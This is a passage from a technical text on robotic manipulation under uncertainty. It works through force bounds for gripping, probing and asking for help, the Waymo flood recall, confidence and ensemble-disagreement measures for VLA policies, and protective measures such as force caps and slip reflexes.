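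In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured a similar effect with recordings of a real robot arm. They put 90% conformal sets around the predictions of a world model, a network that predicts what a camera will see after the robot acts. They then selected calibration examples mostly from small movements and test examples mostly from large ones, for which the model's errors tended to be larger.

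| Difference between calibration and use | Ordinary coverage | Coverage after reweighting | Effective number of calibration examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Mild | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Moderate | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Reweighting gives more influence to calibration examples that resemble those in use. To find the weights, Mittal and Gupta trained a classifier on equal numbers of examples from calibration and from use to tell the two apart. If the classifier gives an example an 80% chance of coming from use, that example gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The classifier needs only the information available before the robot acts, so for a mass estimate nobody would have to weigh the new objects first.

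Weighting the examples reduces the effective sample size. Under the strongest shift, a few examples had such large weights that the 500 were equivalent to only 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 raised that number to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%.

The experiment used only 192 recorded movements from 15 sessions, and the shift was artificial. Reweighting also requires the calibration set to include every kind of situation the robot will meet. If the set contains only dry cups, for example, reweighting can't account for wet ones. Reweighting also fails if the link between appearance and property changes, such as when a supplier starts making a cup with thinner walls that looks the same.

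The problem is circular when the surroundings react to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that plans around a pedestrian's likely path, which itself depends on how the car drives. The method starts with a margin known to be safe, collects data under the current policy and recalibrates. Before each policy change, it adds an allowance for how much the change could alter the pedestrian's behaviour. Calculating that allowance requires a limit on how strongly the pedestrian can react, which may be hard to establish. A robot that handles objects would similarly recalibrate on the objects it chooses whenever its selection rule changes.

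### Recognising an unfamiliar object

A robot should not apply a bound to an object unlike any in its calibration set. Two warning signs are disagreement among the models in an ensemble and a large distance between the new object's image features and those of the nearest training object. An engineer can calculate this distance for familiar objects held out of training, then flag any new object whose distance is greater than 95% of theirs. This threshold will also mistakenly flag about 5% of familiar objects.

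This test detects only an unusual appearance, so a mug filled with lead shot would pass if it looked like other mugs. Contact provides a further check. A large difference between the weight measured during a lift and the visual estimate suggests that the object is unfamiliar in some way.

The robot may also have overlooked part of the object. An interval for a door's friction does not account for a latch that the camera missed. The robot in *Open-World Law-to-Action* allows for an undetected part or movement and looks again when that is worth the time. In the paper's simulated tests, parts that the VLM missed and the limits of the robot's body caused larger losses than wrong guesses about physics.

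If an object is unfamiliar, or its group has fewer than 19 measured examples, the robot needs wider default bounds. An engineer could set the upper bound on mass to the heaviest object allowed in the workspace, and the lower bound on friction to a value measured on wet or oily surfaces. These are assumptions, so the software should not label them as 95% bounds. They may also rule out an ordinary grip. With a default friction coefficient of 0.1, the 0.20 kg cup from the earlier example would need 9.8 N per finger, but its wall buckles at 6 N. The robot would have to gather more evidence or avoid pinching the cup.

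## Choosing an action when the estimate is poor

A robot that is unsure of an object's mass or friction still has to choose an action, which may be to leave the object where it is. Before gripping, it can compare the most force it might need to hold the object with the least force that might damage it.

### Comparing two bounds

1. Calculate an upper bound on the holding force, meaning a force that is 95% likely to be enough to hold the object.
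2. Calculate a lower bound on the damage force, meaning a force that is 95% likely to be too small to damage it.
3. If the holding bound is below the damage bound, grip with a force between them.
4. If it is not, look for a low-risk probe that could change the result, then start again.
5. If no probe would help, try the calculation for a different grip or tool.
6. If that fails too, ask a person who may know more about the object.
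7. If nobody can help, leave the object alone and report the reason.

An engineer should take the bounds from errors on measured objects, as in conformal prediction. For a worked example it is simpler to assume that the errors are independent and follow normal distributions on a log scale. If σₘ, σ_μ and σ_D are the log standard deviations of the mass, the friction coefficient and the damage force *D*, then

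holding bound = (*mg* / 2μ) × exp(1.645 √(σₘ² + σ_μ²))

damage bound = *D* × exp(−1.645 σ_D)

The factor 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% of a normal distribution in one tail.

The table applies this to the thin cup from the earlier example, with illustrative uncertainties.

| | Before weighing | After weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.20 kg, log deviation 0.4 | 0.20 kg, log deviation 0.1 |
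| Friction coefficient | 0.5, log deviation 0.2 | 0.5, log deviation 0.2 |
| Damage force | 6 N, log deviation 0.3 | 6 N, log deviation 0.3 |
| Best estimate of the holding force | 1.96 N | 1.96 N |
| Holding bound | 4.09 N | 2.83 N |
| Damage bound | 3.66 N | 3.66 N |
| Decision | Do not lift | Lift with 2.83 to 3.66 N |

Before weighing the cup, the robot must not lift it, because it might need to apply 4.09 N and can only count on the cup withstanding 3.66 N. Even the best choice of force, about 3.65 N, would leave a 13% chance that the cup slips or buckles. Lifting would look safe if the robot used only its best estimates, which are that the cup needs 1.96 N and can withstand 6 N.

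The robot could weigh the cup by pushing it gently onto a scale. It could also pinch the cup with no more than 3.66 N and lift it 2 mm. The cup would have about an 8% chance of slipping, but a 2 mm fall would do little harm.

Weighing the cup reduces the uncertainty but can also change the estimate. If the cup weighs more than about 0.26 kg, the holding bound is still above 3.66 N and the robot should not pinch it. Given the uncertainty before weighing, this would happen about one time in four.

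The two 5% risks can add up to 10%, but the total is lower if the robot chooses a force well inside the range. At 3.2 N, the weighed cup has about a 1.4% chance of slipping and a 1.8% chance of buckling. An engineer can keep the total below 5% for any force in the range by using 97.5% bounds instead, which narrows the range to 3.04–3.33 N.

The range must also cover the arm's movement. If the robot grips the weighed cup with 3.66 N, it can accelerate upwards at up to about 2.9 m/s² without exceeding the holding bound.

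### Choosing what to measure or change

The robot can use the same calculation to decide whether a probe is worth making. Measuring the cup's friction perfectly, while learning nothing about its mass, would lower the holding bound only from 4.09 to 3.79 N, which is still too high. Weighing the cup is enough if it reduces the log deviation of the mass from 0.4 to about 0.32, so even a crude scale would do. The robot should therefore weigh the cup, which is also much easier than measuring friction.

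A different tool can work without a new measurement. If rubbery fingertips raise the friction coefficient to 0.8 and the relative uncertainty stays the same, the holding bound is 2.56 N and the robot can lift the cup immediately. A tray under the cup would remove most of the need to squeeze it. Wider, softer pads might raise the damage force, but the robot would need evidence of how much.

### What a safety margin costs

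Many controllers use a fixed safety margin instead of bounds. Beveridge and Nayar tested one in their simulated grasps of fruit and vegetables. Their standard controller calculates the force needed for each candidate set of properties and aims for the average. The cautious version aims for the median multiplied by 1.25, a factor the team chose using a separate group of objects.

| | Standard controller | With safety margin |
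|---|---|---|
| Success | 95% (90 to 99%) | 99% (96 to 100%) |
| Average excess force per finger | 0.21 N (0.16 to 0.26 N) | 0.61 N (0.40 to 0.86 N) |
| Average shortfall per finger | 0.33 N (0.09 to 0.68 N) | 0.39 N (0.20 to 0.61 N) |

The margin roughly tripled the excess force and reduced drops by about four in 100 grasps. The increase in force is clear because the ranges for excess force don't overlap, but the reduction in drops is less certain because the ranges for success do. The average shortfall did not decrease, which is surprising for a margin intended to prevent drops.

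The extra 0.4 N is half the width of the safe range that Han measured for tofu (0.5 to 1.3 N), but it would make no difference to a potato. Beveridge and Nayar used excess force as a stand-in for damage in these simulations, so the results do not show how many fruits the cautious version would have bruised.

A fixed multiplier also doesn't adjust for how unsure the robot is. In the earlier example, the three equally likely candidates need 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0 N. The median is 1.2 N, and 1.25 times that is 1.5 N, so the robot would drop the object if the third candidate were right. If the robot then learned by touch that the object almost certainly needs 2.0 N, the target would rise to 2.5 N, a larger margin than it needs. Setting the target at a high percentile of the candidate forces would instead give a wide margin at first and a narrow one once the robot had that evidence. This would still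 work only if the candidates included something close to the truth.

### When to stop probing

Each extra probe takes time, so the robot has to decide when it knows enough. That decision matters most for tasks the robot can't correct or repeat. *Poke and Strike* (Aoyama, Moura and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that has to hit a puck so that it slides to a target beyond the arm's reach. If the robot misjudges the friction, the puck stops in the wrong place and the robot can't retrieve it. However, the robot can nudge the puck within reach before striking it.

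The team trained the system in simulation.

1. A task policy learned to strike the puck while receiving its true friction, mass, centre of mass and bounciness.
2. The team gave this policy wrong values for one property at a time and recorded how quickly its success rate fell. This gave a tolerance for each property, the largest error that still allowed a chosen share of the best success rate.
3. An exploration policy learned to nudge the puck. It earned a reward when the errors in all the estimates were within tolerance and a penalty for pushing the puck out of reach.
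4. An ensemble of five neural networks learned to estimate each property, with an uncertainty, from the movements of the puck and the arm.
5. The team ran the whole system and recorded the uncertainty in the attempts that succeeded. They used a percentile of those values as the threshold for each property.

In use, the robot has no access to the true errors in its estimates, so it nudges the puck until every uncertainty is below its threshold, and then strikes it.

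The tolerances in step 2 strongly affected the success rate. Success depended heavily on sliding friction and the sideways position of the centre of mass, and much less on static friction. With a separate tolerance for each property, the success rate was 90.1%. When the team applied the loosest tolerance to every property, the rate was 47.3%, because the robot stopped before it had estimated the important properties accurately enough. When they applied the tightest tolerance to every property, the exploration policy reached its goal in only 8.0% of attempts, and the overall success rate was 2.9%.

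The robot needed less than 1.2 seconds of nudging on average. The best of seven alternative methods succeeded in 35.4% of attempts, and a policy trained to handle many kinds of puck without exploring them first succeeded in 25.4%.

A real robot arm struck three pucks that slid on ball bearings, nylon and aluminium. The robot estimated their friction coefficients as 0.09, 0.12 and 0.15 respectively, and eight of nine strikes sent the puck to the target, a 20 cm square.

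The method did not work for pucks with a weight to one side. In the simulator, an off-centre weight mostly made the puck spin, but on the real table it also changed the puck's course. Aoyama and colleagues think this happened because the simulator treated the puck as touching the table at a single point. The estimates of the centre of mass were wrong, but the uncertainty stayed above the threshold, so the robot never struck the puck, which is the right result when its model does not fit the object. An engineer would need to add a time limit, after which the robot tries something else or asks for help, because more nudging would not fix the simulator.

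Low uncertainty did not always lead to success. In another test, the robot had to push a box of eggs to the edge of a table without pushing it off. The robot succeeded in all five trials with the eggs on the left side of the box but in only three of five with the eggs on the right, although the team reports that the estimates were correct and the uncertainty fell below the threshold.

The team set each threshold so that 95% of successful attempts would meet it, but the success rate among attempts that meet it can be lower than 95%. Suppose 60 of 100 test runs succeed, and 57 of those meet the threshold. If 20 of the 40 failures also meet it, only 57 of the 77 runs that pass, or 74%, succeed. An engineer should therefore measure the success rate among attempts that pass the threshold. In the team's simulated tests, failures did tend to have higher uncertainty than successes.

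The tolerances also rest on the assumption that an error in one property does not change how much error the task can tolerate in another. This is false for a grip, because errors in mass and friction multiply. The team lists this assumption among the method's limitations.

### Preferring actions with predictable results

A robot can sometimes do a task safely without improving its estimates, by choosing actions whose results it can predict. *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (Faroni, Odesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this with a robot that poured dyed water from a wine bottle into a clear container. The robot had to fill the container to within 2.5 percentage points of a target level. It could pour several times but measured the level only between pours, and it could not remove water.

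The robot predicted the result of each pour using a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that Han used to estimate force. The model takes the current level, the angle of the bottle and the length of the pour, and predicts the new level with a variance that is high for pours unlike any in the training data. The team trained versions of the model on 40, 20, 10 and 5 example pours.

To plan, the robot used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many sequences of actions in the model and spends more time on those that look promising. The standard version scores each option by its average reward so far, plus a bonus for options it has rarely tried. The team multiplied this score by 1 − δ, where

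δᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the uncertainty of option *i* and τ sets how strongly the planner avoids uncertain options. The team set τ to 0.1. If two pours have the same score but uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.3, the planner multiplies the first pour's score by 0.88 and the second's by 0.12. The planner also discards some options before trying them, mostly those with above-average uncertainty.

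Faroni and colleagues compared this planner with the standard one and with a simple cautious method, which added twice the model's uncertainty to the predicted level. They ran 30 tests for each combination. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of pours in brackets.

| Example pours in training | Standard planner | Inflated predictions | Planner that prefers predictable pours |
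|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% (1.45) | 100% (1.70) | 100% (2.05) |
| 20 | 66% (1.80) | 93% (2.55) | 97% (2.50) |
| 10 | 60% (1.65) | 97% (2.60) | 100% (2.75) |
| 5 | 64% (1.20) | 97% (2.85) | 97% (2.40) |

With only five examples, the new planner succeeded almost every time, but it needed twice as many pours as the standard planner. Part of that difference may come from the standard planner's failures, since pouring too much ended a test early. An earlier uncertainty-aware planner did no better than the standard one, probably because it did too little to avoid uncertain pours.

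Simply inflating the predictions did about as well, since the difference between 97% and 100% is a single test. This works because pouring too much can't be undone, while a robot that overestimates how much a pour will add pours too little and can top up the container. Gripping can cause harm if the estimate is wrong in either direction, so it needs both an upper and a lower bound.

For handling objects, the equivalent of a predictable pour could be a grip and route that the robot has used many times with similar objects. This reduces surprises from the robot's own movements but does not show whether a particular cup is full.

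### Asking a person

KnowNo, which researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind published in 2023, was an influential early method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability. KnowNo sets a cut-off by applying conformal prediction to earlier cases in which the right action is known, and the robot keeps every action with a probability above it. If only one action is left, the robot takes it, and if several are left, it asks the person to choose.

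If the two bowls have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40 and the cut-off is 0.2, the robot keeps both options and asks. If the cut-off were 0.5, it would keep only the first bowl and go ahead. On average, the options the robot keeps include the right action in a chosen share of cases, with the same limits as any conformal guarantee.

Later methods are meant to reduce the number of unnecessary questions a robot asks. In introspective planning, a 2024 method, the language model first looks up written reasoning about similar tasks. This helps it rule out unsafe or unsuitable actions before the robot decides whether to ask.

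These methods work well for questions about what the person wants, because the person knows the answer. People are much less reliable about physical properties. In the tests on household photographs described earlier, the median human guess of an object's mass had an average log error of 0.459. If those errors are normally distributed, their log standard deviation is about 0.58, worse than the robot's existing 0.4 for the cup. Combining the two estimates would reduce the deviation to about 0.33 if their errors were independent. The holding bound would then be 3.69 N, still just above the damage bound of 3.66 N.

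A robot should therefore ask about facts the person is likely to know. Someone who has just made coffee can say whether the cup is full, and the owner of a vase can say whether it has been glued. The person can also weigh the object, put it on a tray or move it. General permission to go ahead is less useful because it does not change the cup's weight or strength, but it can change how much risk is acceptable, for example if the owner says the cup is going in the bin anyway.

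Questions take up people's time, so the robot needs to compare that time with the harm a question might prevent. Suppose that cleaning up a spilt cup of cold water takes ten minutes and answering a question takes 30 seconds. Before the robot weighs the cup, the 13% risk of a spill means an average of 78 seconds of cleaning, so a question that settles the matter is worth asking. After weighing, the risk is about 3% and the average falls to about 19 seconds, so the robot should lift the cup without asking. This calculation is unsuitable for hot coffee near a child, because nobody should trade a burn against half a minute of an adult's time.

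A robot that asks a person for help has to be safe while it waits for the answer. It can leave a cup on the table for an hour, but a self-driving car at 40 miles per hour covers about 18 metres every second, so the car has to decide what to do about water on the road before anyone can answer.

### When slowing down is not cautious

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied driverless Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Waymo told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) links the recall to severe weather in San Antonio.

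Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and reported to NHTSA that all of them had the defect. On higher-speed roads, it reported, the cars tended to slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that might be flooded too deeply to drive through. On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes as an interim remedy. In May 2026, the company was still developing the final one.

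The car had detected the danger but chose the wrong action, so a better wetness sensor would not have been enough to prevent this. Slowing down is a sensible response to many kinds of uncertainty on the road because it shortens the braking distance, reduces the force of a collision and makes skidding on a thin film of water less likely. But even a slow car can float in deep water. If a car's underside has an area of 8 m², every 10 cm of water above the floor lifts it with a force equal to the weight of about 800 kg, until water leaks in. If that car weighs 2,400 kg, it would start to float when the water is 30 cm above its floor.

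A reduced action is cautious only if it lowers the harm in the situation that the robot is worried about.

| Reduced action | Harm it lowers | Harm it leaves or increases |
|---|---|---|
| Grip more lightly | Crushing | Dropping |
| Lift only 2 mm | Damage from a fall | Crushing |
| Pour a little at a time | Overflow | None, but the task takes longer |
| Drive more slowly | Collisions and skidding | Floating or stalling in deep water |
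| Stop in the road | Driving into deep water | Being hit from behind, or blocking traffic |

An engineer can compare the options by assigning a penalty to each outcome. Suppose driving into deep water has a penalty of 100, driving slowly through a puddle has a penalty of 0, and stopping and turning round has a penalty of 2. If there is a 20% chance that the water is deep, driving on slowly has an average penalty of 20. Turning round is better if the chance of deep water is above 2%.

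In May, a month after the interim remedy restricted where its cars could drive, Waymo suspended service in six US cities when its cars again drove on flooded roads during storms. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions footage of a car in Atlanta stopped in water almost up to its headlights. The interim restrictions covered higher-speed roads with an elevated risk of flooding, so they may not have applied to every street that flooded that month. They also depended on predicting where water would be, whereas a rule that stops the car at the water's edge would work on any road where the car detects a flood.

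Stopping can also cause harm. During a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). According to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026), Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled. Waymo then paused the service. A car that detects deep water should therefore stop early enough to turn round or pull over, since a stationary car in a junction can hold up an ambulance.

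### Too much caution

A robot that refuses too often is of little use, but better measurements can reduce refusals without increasing the risk. Given the robot's uncertainties before it weighed the cup, the procedure allows a lift only if the estimated damage force is at least 3.4 times the estimated holding force. The ratio was 2.6 for Han's tofu, 2.4 for the blueberry and about 3.3 for the tomato and the business card, so a robot this unsure of their properties would refuse to lift any of them. Han's robot managed all four because it measured their limits first. After a weighing as good as the one in the example, the required ratio falls to 2.37, which all four meet, although the blueberry only just does.

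An engineer can also match the accepted risk to the harm a drop would cause. Dropping a cup of cold water over a sink does little damage, so the engineer might accept a 20% chance of slipping instead of 5%. This lowers the holding bound for the unweighed cup from 4.09 to 2.86 N, and the robot can lift it without a probe. The same setting would be reckless for hot coffee. A single confidence level for every task will tend to be too strict for some objects and too lax for others.

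Delay can also cause harm. If a care robot spends 20 seconds probing a glass, a thirsty person may reach for it and fall. In a packing plant that handles one peach every two seconds, probing each peach for one second would cut output by a third unless the robot could do other work at the same time. Probing only the peaches for which the two bounds conflict would make more sense.

People who work with an overcautious robot may also work around its safeguards. Someone who has to approve 50 harmless lifts a day will probably start approving them without looking, and may miss a dangerous one. A supervisor who is behind schedule may raise the force limit for every object or switch off the check. Factories have long had this problem with machine guards, and ISO 14119, the international standard for guard interlocks, covers ways to reduce people's motivation to defeat the interlocks.

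An override is safer if it applies to only one attempt on one object and leaves the fixed limits on force and speed in place. The robot should also record each refusal, along with the two bounds and the property that contributed most to the conflict. If most refusals come from uncertainty about mass, for example, a scale built into the work surface could prevent many of them. If people often override the robot and the objects come to no harm, the bounds are probably too wide for those objects, and the engineer should recalibrate them on more examples.

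## Policies without an explicit estimate, and limits that do not depend on one

To compare a holding bound with a damage bound, a robot needs estimates of the object's mass, friction and strength. A VLA policy usually provides none of them. At each step, OpenVLA, a widely used open-source policy, turns camera images and an instruction into seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to turn it and one to open or close the gripper. If the robot grips a cup too hard, an engineer cannot look up a mass estimate to check, because the policy does not output one.

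An engineer can still measure the policy's confidence in its movements, or how much the outputs of several copies of it differ, and check whether either measure predicts failure.

### Confidence in a movement

OpenVLA picks each of its seven numbers from a fixed list of options and gives every option a probability. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, took the probabilities of the seven chosen options and used their average as the policy's confidence:

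*c* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₇) / 7

An average can hide a low probability for an important part of the action, such as the gripper command. If six of the probabilities are 0.9 and the one for the gripper is 0.3, the confidence is still 0.81.

The policy learned these probabilities by imitating demonstrations, so a confidence of 0.81 does not necessarily mean an 81% chance of success. Zollo and Zemel compared confidence with success rate for four VLA policies in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. They used 500 attempts for each of 22 combinations of policy and task set. Their main tests used the confidence before the first movement. They sorted the attempts into 12 equal groups by confidence, then calculated the calibration error as the average gap between a group's average confidence and its success rate.

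OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to have smaller calibration errors on task sets where they succeeded more often. This correlation was weaker for UniVLA and NORA, which encode movements in a more compressed form.

Two simple changes reduced the calibration error. In the first, GPT-4o-mini reworded each instruction in 20 ways, and the team averaged the policy's confidence over the reworded versions while the robot followed the original. This cut OpenVLA's error by up to about 40%, but the results for MolmoAct were mixed. The second change used recorded successes and failures to correct each of the seven probabilities separately, because some were up to twice as badly calibrated as others. This reduced the error by almost 20% in some cases.

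The confidence was most reliable around the middle of a task. Late in a failed attempt, the policy can assign very high confidence to its next movement even though the task can no longer succeed. In one simulated attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, confidence dropped sharply before the robot touched the bottle, which it later knocked over. Zollo and Zemel suggest stopping the robot if its hand is close to an object and its confidence is in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task. That rule could have kept the robot from knocking over the bottle, but it would also have stopped another attempt that succeeded.

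### Disagreement between copies

Many newer policies use flow matching instead of a list of options with probabilities. Flow matching starts with random numbers and, in small steps, turns them into a series of movements. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, the direction and speed at which the numbers should change.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned two copies of a policy on the same data in different orders, to make a small ensemble. They then compared the copies' velocities:

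disagreement = average of [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × |*v*₁ − *v*₂|²

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two velocities, and *s* runs from 0 for random numbers to 1 for the finished movement. The weight *s*/(1 − *s*) is 1 halfway through and 9 at *s* = 0.9, so differences count most when *s* is near 1.

The policies tended to do worse on tasks where their copies disagreed more. For three policies, the rank correlation between disagreement and failure had a strength of 0.44 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match.

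The team also used disagreement to detect failures during an attempt. They set the alarm threshold using conformal prediction on 10 or 20 successful attempts per task. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm, was 72% overall and 73% on a real arm. The best alternative scored eight points lower overall.

The alarm did not go off in 81% of successful attempts, which implies that it caught about 63% of failures. If 100 out of 1,000 attempts fail, at these rates it would catch 63 failures and interrupt 171 attempts that would have succeeded, so only about one in four interruptions would be correct. Using four copies instead of two raised the balanced accuracy on the real arm from 73% to 78%, but increased the extra calculation time from 89 to 251 milliseconds.

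### Neither study hid a weight

Zollo and Zemel reworded instructions and varied the starting positions in simulation. Römer and colleagues changed instructions, layouts and camera viewpoints, and added background objects such as fruit or a pan to the real scenes. Neither study changed an object's mass or friction while keeping its appearance the same. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that complex contact dynamics may make a simple-looking scene difficult for the policy.

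Before the robot touches the full or the empty drinks can, the policy receives the same images, arm position and instruction for both, so its confidence and the disagreement between its copies are also the same. Confidence might be low for both cans if the demonstrators had gripped such cans in different ways, but it could not show which can was full. Once the robot starts lifting, the load may change the arm's motion or a force reading, so confidence or disagreement calculated then could differ between the cans.

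*PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on objects with hidden physical differences. The robot has to throw an object into a container beyond its reach, so an error in mass, centre of mass or friction can make it miss. In the simulator, the team multiplied each object's mass by 0.5 to 2 and its friction by 0.8 to 1.2, and moved its centre of mass by up to 15 mm in each direction, all independently of the object's appearance.

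The benchmark has nine tasks, which combine three kinds of object with three kinds of destination. The object's mass can be evenly spread, concentrated at one end or able to shift during the throw. The destination can be a single container, one of several containers or a moving container. The team fine-tuned three policies on each task and tested them over 50 attempts per task.

They also built a real version with three 3D-printed cubes that looked identical. One was uniform, one had a piece of metal near a corner, and one was hollow and light. For the light cube, they put slippery tape on the robot's fingers. Each policy had 50 throws per cube.

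| Policy | Main feature | Success in simulation | Success with real cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | General-purpose | 0.9% | 10.7% |
| DynamicVLA | Reacts quickly | 0.2% | 0% |
| ForceVLA | Uses a force sensor in the wrist | 2.4% | 51.3% |

The simulated scores are weak evidence about physical understanding, because about 89% of failures happened before the throw. The policies often failed to reach the object or dropped it. Only about 21% of attempts reached the throw, and 5.6% of those throws landed in the container. When the team turned off all random variation, ForceVLA's success rate with a single fixed container rose from 3.3% to 35.3%. But this also removed changes in lighting, camera position and layout, so the hidden properties may explain only part of the rise.

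In a more direct test, the policies received the true physical properties as an extra input. For evenly weighted objects and a single fixed container, the success rate rose by 12.5 percentage points for GR00T N1.7 and 24 points for ForceVLA. DynamicVLA did not improve, possibly because it rarely managed to grasp anything.

Tests with real cubes gave similar evidence. GR00T N1.7, which had no force readings, succeeded in 16% of throws with the uniform cube and 4% with the light one. ForceVLA, which had them, succeeded in 58% and 40%. The two policies differ in more than the force sensor, so a fairer comparison would train one policy with and without force readings. Vo and colleagues report only success rates, which don't show whether confidence or disagreement would have predicted the misses.

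### Should the policy use an explicit estimate?

An engineer can check a robot's explicit estimate of a cup's mass by weighing the cup, put a bound on the error, and look up the estimate in a log after an accident. With an end-to-end policy, which goes straight from images to movements, the engineer would have to work out from the movements whether the robot had misjudged the weight or aimed badly.

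The robot can also reuse an estimate. *Enhancing Regrasping Efficiency Using Prior Grasping Perceptions with Soft Fingertips* points out that a gripper relying only on touch feedback has to lift slowly, because the force it needs changes as the table stops supporting the object, and the gripper responds with a delay. The paper's robot measures the object's weight and centre of gravity during a careful first lift, then uses them to calculate the force for later grasps before lifting, even if it grips the object in a different place.

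The argument for end-to-end learning is that even a correct estimate can lead to a wrong action if the formula that uses it is wrong. A policy trained on successful grasps of bags of rice needs no formula for how the rice shifts, and nobody has to measure the rice to label the training data. A policy can still learn the wrong grip if its demonstrations are unrepresentative, such as when every milk carton in them was full.

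Explicit estimates are easier to justify when a mistake could hurt someone, because an engineer can check how often an object's true mass falls outside a bound without dropping anything. The engineer can only learn how often an end-to-end policy drops heavy cartons by letting it try to lift them.

A team can combine approaches by giving a learned policy an estimate as an input, as in Phys2Real, ViTacPhys and the PhyDEX test with true properties. The team then doesn't have to write a formula for the movement, but the policy may ignore the estimate or use it badly. An engineer can test this by raising the mass input from 0.2 to 0.4 kg, with the same images, and checking that the grip gets firmer. Entering a cautious value does not guarantee a safe action, because an upper bound on mass, for example, may make the policy grip hard enough to crush the object.

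Another option is to keep the estimate outside the policy and use it to limit the policy's commands. For the weighed cup in the earlier example, the permitted range was 2.83 to 3.66 N per finger. A separate program would reduce a 5 N command to 3.66 N and raise a 2 N command to 2.83 N. If the minimum exceeded the maximum, the program would block the lift. This works even with a policy that makes no estimates, but the separate estimates must still be good enough to set the range.

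### Protection when every estimate is wrong

Some protections work whether or not the robot has an estimate. Each reduces some kinds of harm and leaves others.

| Protection | Error it contains | Harm it leaves or increases |
|---|---|---|
| Soft fingers | Closing slightly too far on a firm object | Crushing very soft objects, and dropping |
| Force cap | Overestimating how much force an object can take, if its true limit is above the cap | Dropping heavy or slippery objects |
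| Slip reflex | Underestimating mass or overestimating friction | Crushing, because the grip tightens |
| Compliant arm control | Misjudging where an object or surface is | Sagging or rising if the weight is wrong |
| Speed and force limits near people | A movement that would hit a person too hard | Damage to the object, and injury from a hot or sharp load |

#### Soft fingers and slip reflexes

In *FORTE*, Shang, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested soft, 3D-printed fingers with and without touch feedback. When the fingers bend around an object, the bending squeezes air channels inside them. Sensors outside the fingers measure the change in air pressure, and software estimates the grip force from it with an error of about 0.2 N for forces up to 8 N.

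The software detects slipping from vibrations, typically within 100 milliseconds. When an object repeatedly sticks and slides, the pressure signal gets stronger at frequencies between 10 and 50 Hz. If the signal in this range rises quickly enough, the gripper closes a little further.

Shang and colleagues tested three ways of controlling the fingers on 31 kinds of object, with ten attempts for each kind and method.

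| Control method | Overall success |
|---|---|
| Close the fingers completely, without feedback | 60% |
| Grip with 0.25 N and keep the gripper still | 52.6% |
| Grip with 0.25 N and tighten after each slip | 91.9% |

With the first method, the gripper broke the surface of eight of the 14 kinds of fragile object. A raw egg and a chocolate ball survived every attempt, and the team thinks they probably would not have with a rigid gripper. The soft fingers therefore prevented some crushing, but the gripper permanently deformed blueberries and marshmallows.

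The fixed 0.25 N grip was too weak for most ordinary objects. At that force per finger and a friction coefficient of 0.5, two fingers can hold only about 25 grams. On everyday objects such as food packages, the gripper succeeded in 85% of attempts with the slip reflex and 1.25% without it. With the reflex, it also lifted 13 of the 14 kinds of fragile object every time. A person placed each object between the fingers, so the tests did not cover mistakes in choosing where to grip.

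A slip reflex reduces the need to estimate friction in advance, and in Beveridge and Nayar's simulations it prevented drops about as well as estimating the properties. But it can act only after the object has started to move. During a 100-millisecond delay, an object in free fall drops 4.9 cm, or about 5 mm if friction still supports 90% of its weight. The FORTE gripper lifted at 5 mm per second, so most slips happened close to the table, where they could do little harm. The same delay would matter more if the robot were swinging a glass across a room.

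The detector can also miss slips. UT Austin's *Robot Hands So Sensitive They Can Grab a Potato Chip* reports that the system recognised 93% of slips with no false alarms. However, the paper gives an overall F1 score of 0.91, a measure that combines missed slips and false alarms. With no false alarms, that score would mean the system recognised only about 83% of slips. The team is still working to make the sensors less sensitive to temperature and to catch objects that are already slipping.

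A slip reflex also needs an upper limit on force. The wall of the wet, heavy cup in the worked example buckles before the grip is firm enough to hold the cup, so a gripper that tightened after every slip would crush it. If the cup keeps slipping while it is just above the table, the robot should put it down instead of squeezing harder.

#### Force caps

A force cap limits how hard the fingers can press, whatever the policy outputs. On a position-controlled gripper, an engineer can often set the cap by limiting the motor current, so that the fingers stop closing when they meet enough resistance. The cap should be lower than the maximum allowed force, because the actual force can briefly overshoot, as it did in the *FORGE-plus* assembly tests.

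The cap also limits how much the robot can lift. By the grip-force formula, two fingers capped at 5 N each can hold about 0.51 kg at a friction coefficient of 0.5, and about 0.25 kg at a coefficient of 0.25. A full one-litre milk carton would slip out even when dry. If the engineer lowered the cap to 1.3 N to protect Han's tofu, the robot could hold only about 0.13 kg at a coefficient of 0.5.

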